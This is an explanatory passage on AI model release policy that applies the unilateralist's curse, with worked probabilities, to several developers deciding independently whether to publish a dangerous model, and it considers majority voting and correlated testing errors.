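Some steps also turn out to be irreversible, so a gradual release gives a company time to learn only if it keeps control of the model in the meantime. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

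### When any one developer can release

All of these rules are harder to apply well when several companies decide separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagined a group of scientists who have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Each scientist can publish the discovery, which might help people build defences or a weapon. Even if they all want to do good, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to publish, and one publication is enough to make the information public.

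Suppose five developers have each trained a similar model that is too dangerous to publish. Each tests its model carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Each developer would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2% to bring the combined chance back down to 10%. A standard of proof strict enough for one company may therefore be too lax for an industry. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because nobody can undo a mistaken release.

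Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should discuss the decision with one another, or give more weight to others' decisions not to act. If Tarn concludes from its tests that its model is safe to publish, but four rivals have withheld similar models, it should doubt the tests. The rivals may have had commercial reasons, though, so Tarn should try to find out why they held back. A vote would help more. If the five developers published only when at least three judged the models safe, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 0.9%.

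These figures assume that the developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed biology test, they will probably all make the same mistake. If their mistakes always coincide, the chance of a mistaken release is 10% whether one developer decides or a majority has to agree. Independent tests are therefore worth running even when they cover the same danger.

The curse also works in reverse when any one participant can stop a project. If five reviewers must all approve a harmless model and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. The American biology policy has this problem to some extent, because a scientist, a university committee, the review body and the funding agency can each stop a project. AI companies face the opposite problem, since each can usually release its own model whatever the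 others think.
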